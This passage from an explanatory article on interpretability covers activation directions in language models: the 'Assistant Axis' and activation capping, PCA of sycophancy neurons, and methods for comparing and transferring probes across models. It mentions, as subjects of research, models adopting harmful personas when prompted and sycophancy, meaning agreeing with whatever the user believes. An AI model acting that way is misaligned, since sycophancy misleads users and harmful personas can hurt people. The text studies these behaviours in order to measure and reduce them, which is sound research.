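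Lu and colleagues also subtracted the mean activation of the fully played characters from the default Assistant's mean activation, and called this difference of means the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. They recommend using this vector instead of the first component for other models, where the first component might represent something else.

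Steering along the axis changed behavior. Moving activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to claim another identity. Moving them towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that ask for a harmful persona. A gentler method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only if its score along the axis $v$ falls below a limit $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0).$$

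In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit using the same kinds of tests, so capping may work somewhat less well on new prompts. The experiment is still good evidence that the axis affects behavior, which the component counts alone don't provide.

### Why fewer components can mean less

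A model may need few components because it represents few distinctions. Suppose one model separates eight characters only into humans and non-humans, so a single component explains all the variance. Another gives each character its own equally strong direction, so explaining 70% of the variance takes five components. The first representation is more compact, but a probe can't use it to distinguish between two human characters, such as a judge and a poet.

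Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, in 23 models. In each model, they selected MLP neurons that predict sycophancy and ran PCA on those neurons' activations. Explaining 90% of the variance took between 2 and 22 components, depending on the model. In the reported figures, this number has a correlation of about −0.03 with the paper's measure of how well the components separate sycophantic examples from others, so models that needed fewer components did not tend to show better separation.

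A high probe score doesn't show that a concept shapes much of the representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They argue that the two scores can't show which property matters more because they aren't on a common scale. They instead predict the activations from the properties and measure how much worse the prediction gets when one property is left out.

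### Matching directions across models

The usual way to compare directions from different models is to compare the scores they give a shared set of items. We can't take the cosine similarity between a direction with 4,096 numbers and one with 5,120, and even at equal width, the coordinates of two separately trained models don't correspond to each other.

Lu and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how strongly each character loaded on a component, then correlated these loadings between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero with Gemma. Trait loadings agreed more closely, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three components. Comparing components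 of the same rank can understate agreement, because two models may have the same components in a different order.

**Canonical correlation.** This method searches for the best match instead of fixing the components in advance. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same texts, it finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that give the most strongly correlated scores:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\ Yb).$$

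Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) runs the same texts through two models and finds a weighted sum of each model's components so that the two resulting scores are as correlated as possible. It then looks for further pairs of weighted sums whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Rotating or stretching either model's activations doesn't change the result. But with 100 texts and 50 components per model, the first correlation is always 1, even for pure noise, so the weights need testing on new texts.

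**Anchor projection.** Kim and Han describe each direction by its relation to 300 fixed texts, called anchors. If $h_i$ is the activation for anchor $i$ and $\mu$ is the mean over all the anchors, a direction $v$ gets the coordinates

$$c_i = \frac{(h_i - \mu)^\top v}{\|h_i - \mu\|\,\|v\|}.$$

With the four product reviews from the first section as anchors, the sentiment direction becomes (0.32, −0.32, 0.32, −0.32). A model of width 3 with the same four points, but rotated, would give the same list.

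To transfer a direction to a new model, Kim and Han average its coordinates over several source models. They then center the new model's anchor activations, scale each to norm 1, multiply each by its averaged coordinate, and add the results. This requires no labeled examples from the new model, but the sum favors directions along which the anchors vary most. In the review example, a direction halfway between length and sentiment has nine times as much length as sentiment after the transfer.

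The type of vector also affects comparisons across models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared vectors fitted on five overlapping sets of questions. Even for the least similar pair of fits, the difference of means typically had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while probe weights had 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another. Comparing probe weights between models would therefore mix real differences between the models with variation caused by the choice of questions.

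### How much geometry models share

Wang and colleagues applied canonical correlation analysis to their sycophancy components. The first correlation averaged 0.94 over pairs of models, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen neurons. The average over all canonical pairs was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for the random neurons. This average was 0.75 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, 0.63 within a model family and 0.48 between families.

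The figure of 0.94 probably overstates what the models share, because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for predicting the same labels. Suppose each model's score is +1 or −1 according to the label, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each score then classifies 97.7% of texts correctly, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.80 even though they share only the label. Computing the correlation separately within each class would remove this effect.

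Kim and Han compared difference-of-means directions for ten behaviors. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, directions for the same behavior had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. Between Gemma and the other four, the average was 0.19, and it was slightly negative for factual questions and science. They also held out each model in turn and tested it with probes trained on the others. AUROC averaged 0.95 when the held-out model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma.

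Some of that success may come from the probes distinguishing between datasets rather than concepts. The transferred toxicity probes scored about 1.00, but the toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles. When both classes came from the same dataset, the average scores over the first four models were 0.88 for sentiment and 0.77 for emotion.

Transferred directions also steered Mistral, though less strongly than Mistral's own directions. The transferred refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points between the most negative and most positive steering strengths, compared with 31 for Mistral's own direction and 3 for a random one. For sentiment, the transferred direction had less than half the effect of Mistral's own. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) instead learned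 a linear map between two models. The map also worked for other concepts, and vectors from smaller models could steer larger ones.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how a prompt moves the activations of about 1,000 words in base models from six families. No single direction described the movement, since the first component explained only 7–15% of its variance. But the pattern of which words moved alike was partly shared across models, and similarities between words in one model predicted the movement of held-out words in another better than chance.

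They also compared each model's pattern with that of Qwen2.5-32B. Similarity correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but at only 0.31 with its size. This suggests that more capable models organize these movements in more similar ways. But Qwen2.5-32B came from the family that supplied the most models, so similarity within that family may account for part of the correlation.

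### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Matching is easier when one model is a further-trained version of another, because the two share coordinates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The difference of means had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. The probes' mistakes also transferred, with 29–42% of harmless prompts flagged when they merely sounded harmful.

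A direction can rotate without much loss of accuracy if it turns towards directions in which the activations barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) takes this into account by weighting the cosine similarity between two probes by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

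The covariance-weighted cosine similarity between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the test texts. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or 0.98. For truth probes tested on unfamiliar kinds of statement, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. Because the correlation depends only on scores, it can also be used to compare probes from models of different widths.

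In *Probing by Analogy*, Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations without losing performance on the task. Such a probe is in effect a short list of weighted texts, so one could rebuild it in another model by running the same texts through that model. They report that rotating, stretching or shifting the activation space doesn't affect their probes. They also found that simple transformations like these sometimes partly explain why a base model's probe does badly on a fine-tuned version.

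A budget of 10 activations isn't comparable to a budget of 10 components. Each activation comes from a chosen text and is a full vector that may mix hundreds of components, so the direction the 10 activations add up to can still depend on all of those components.
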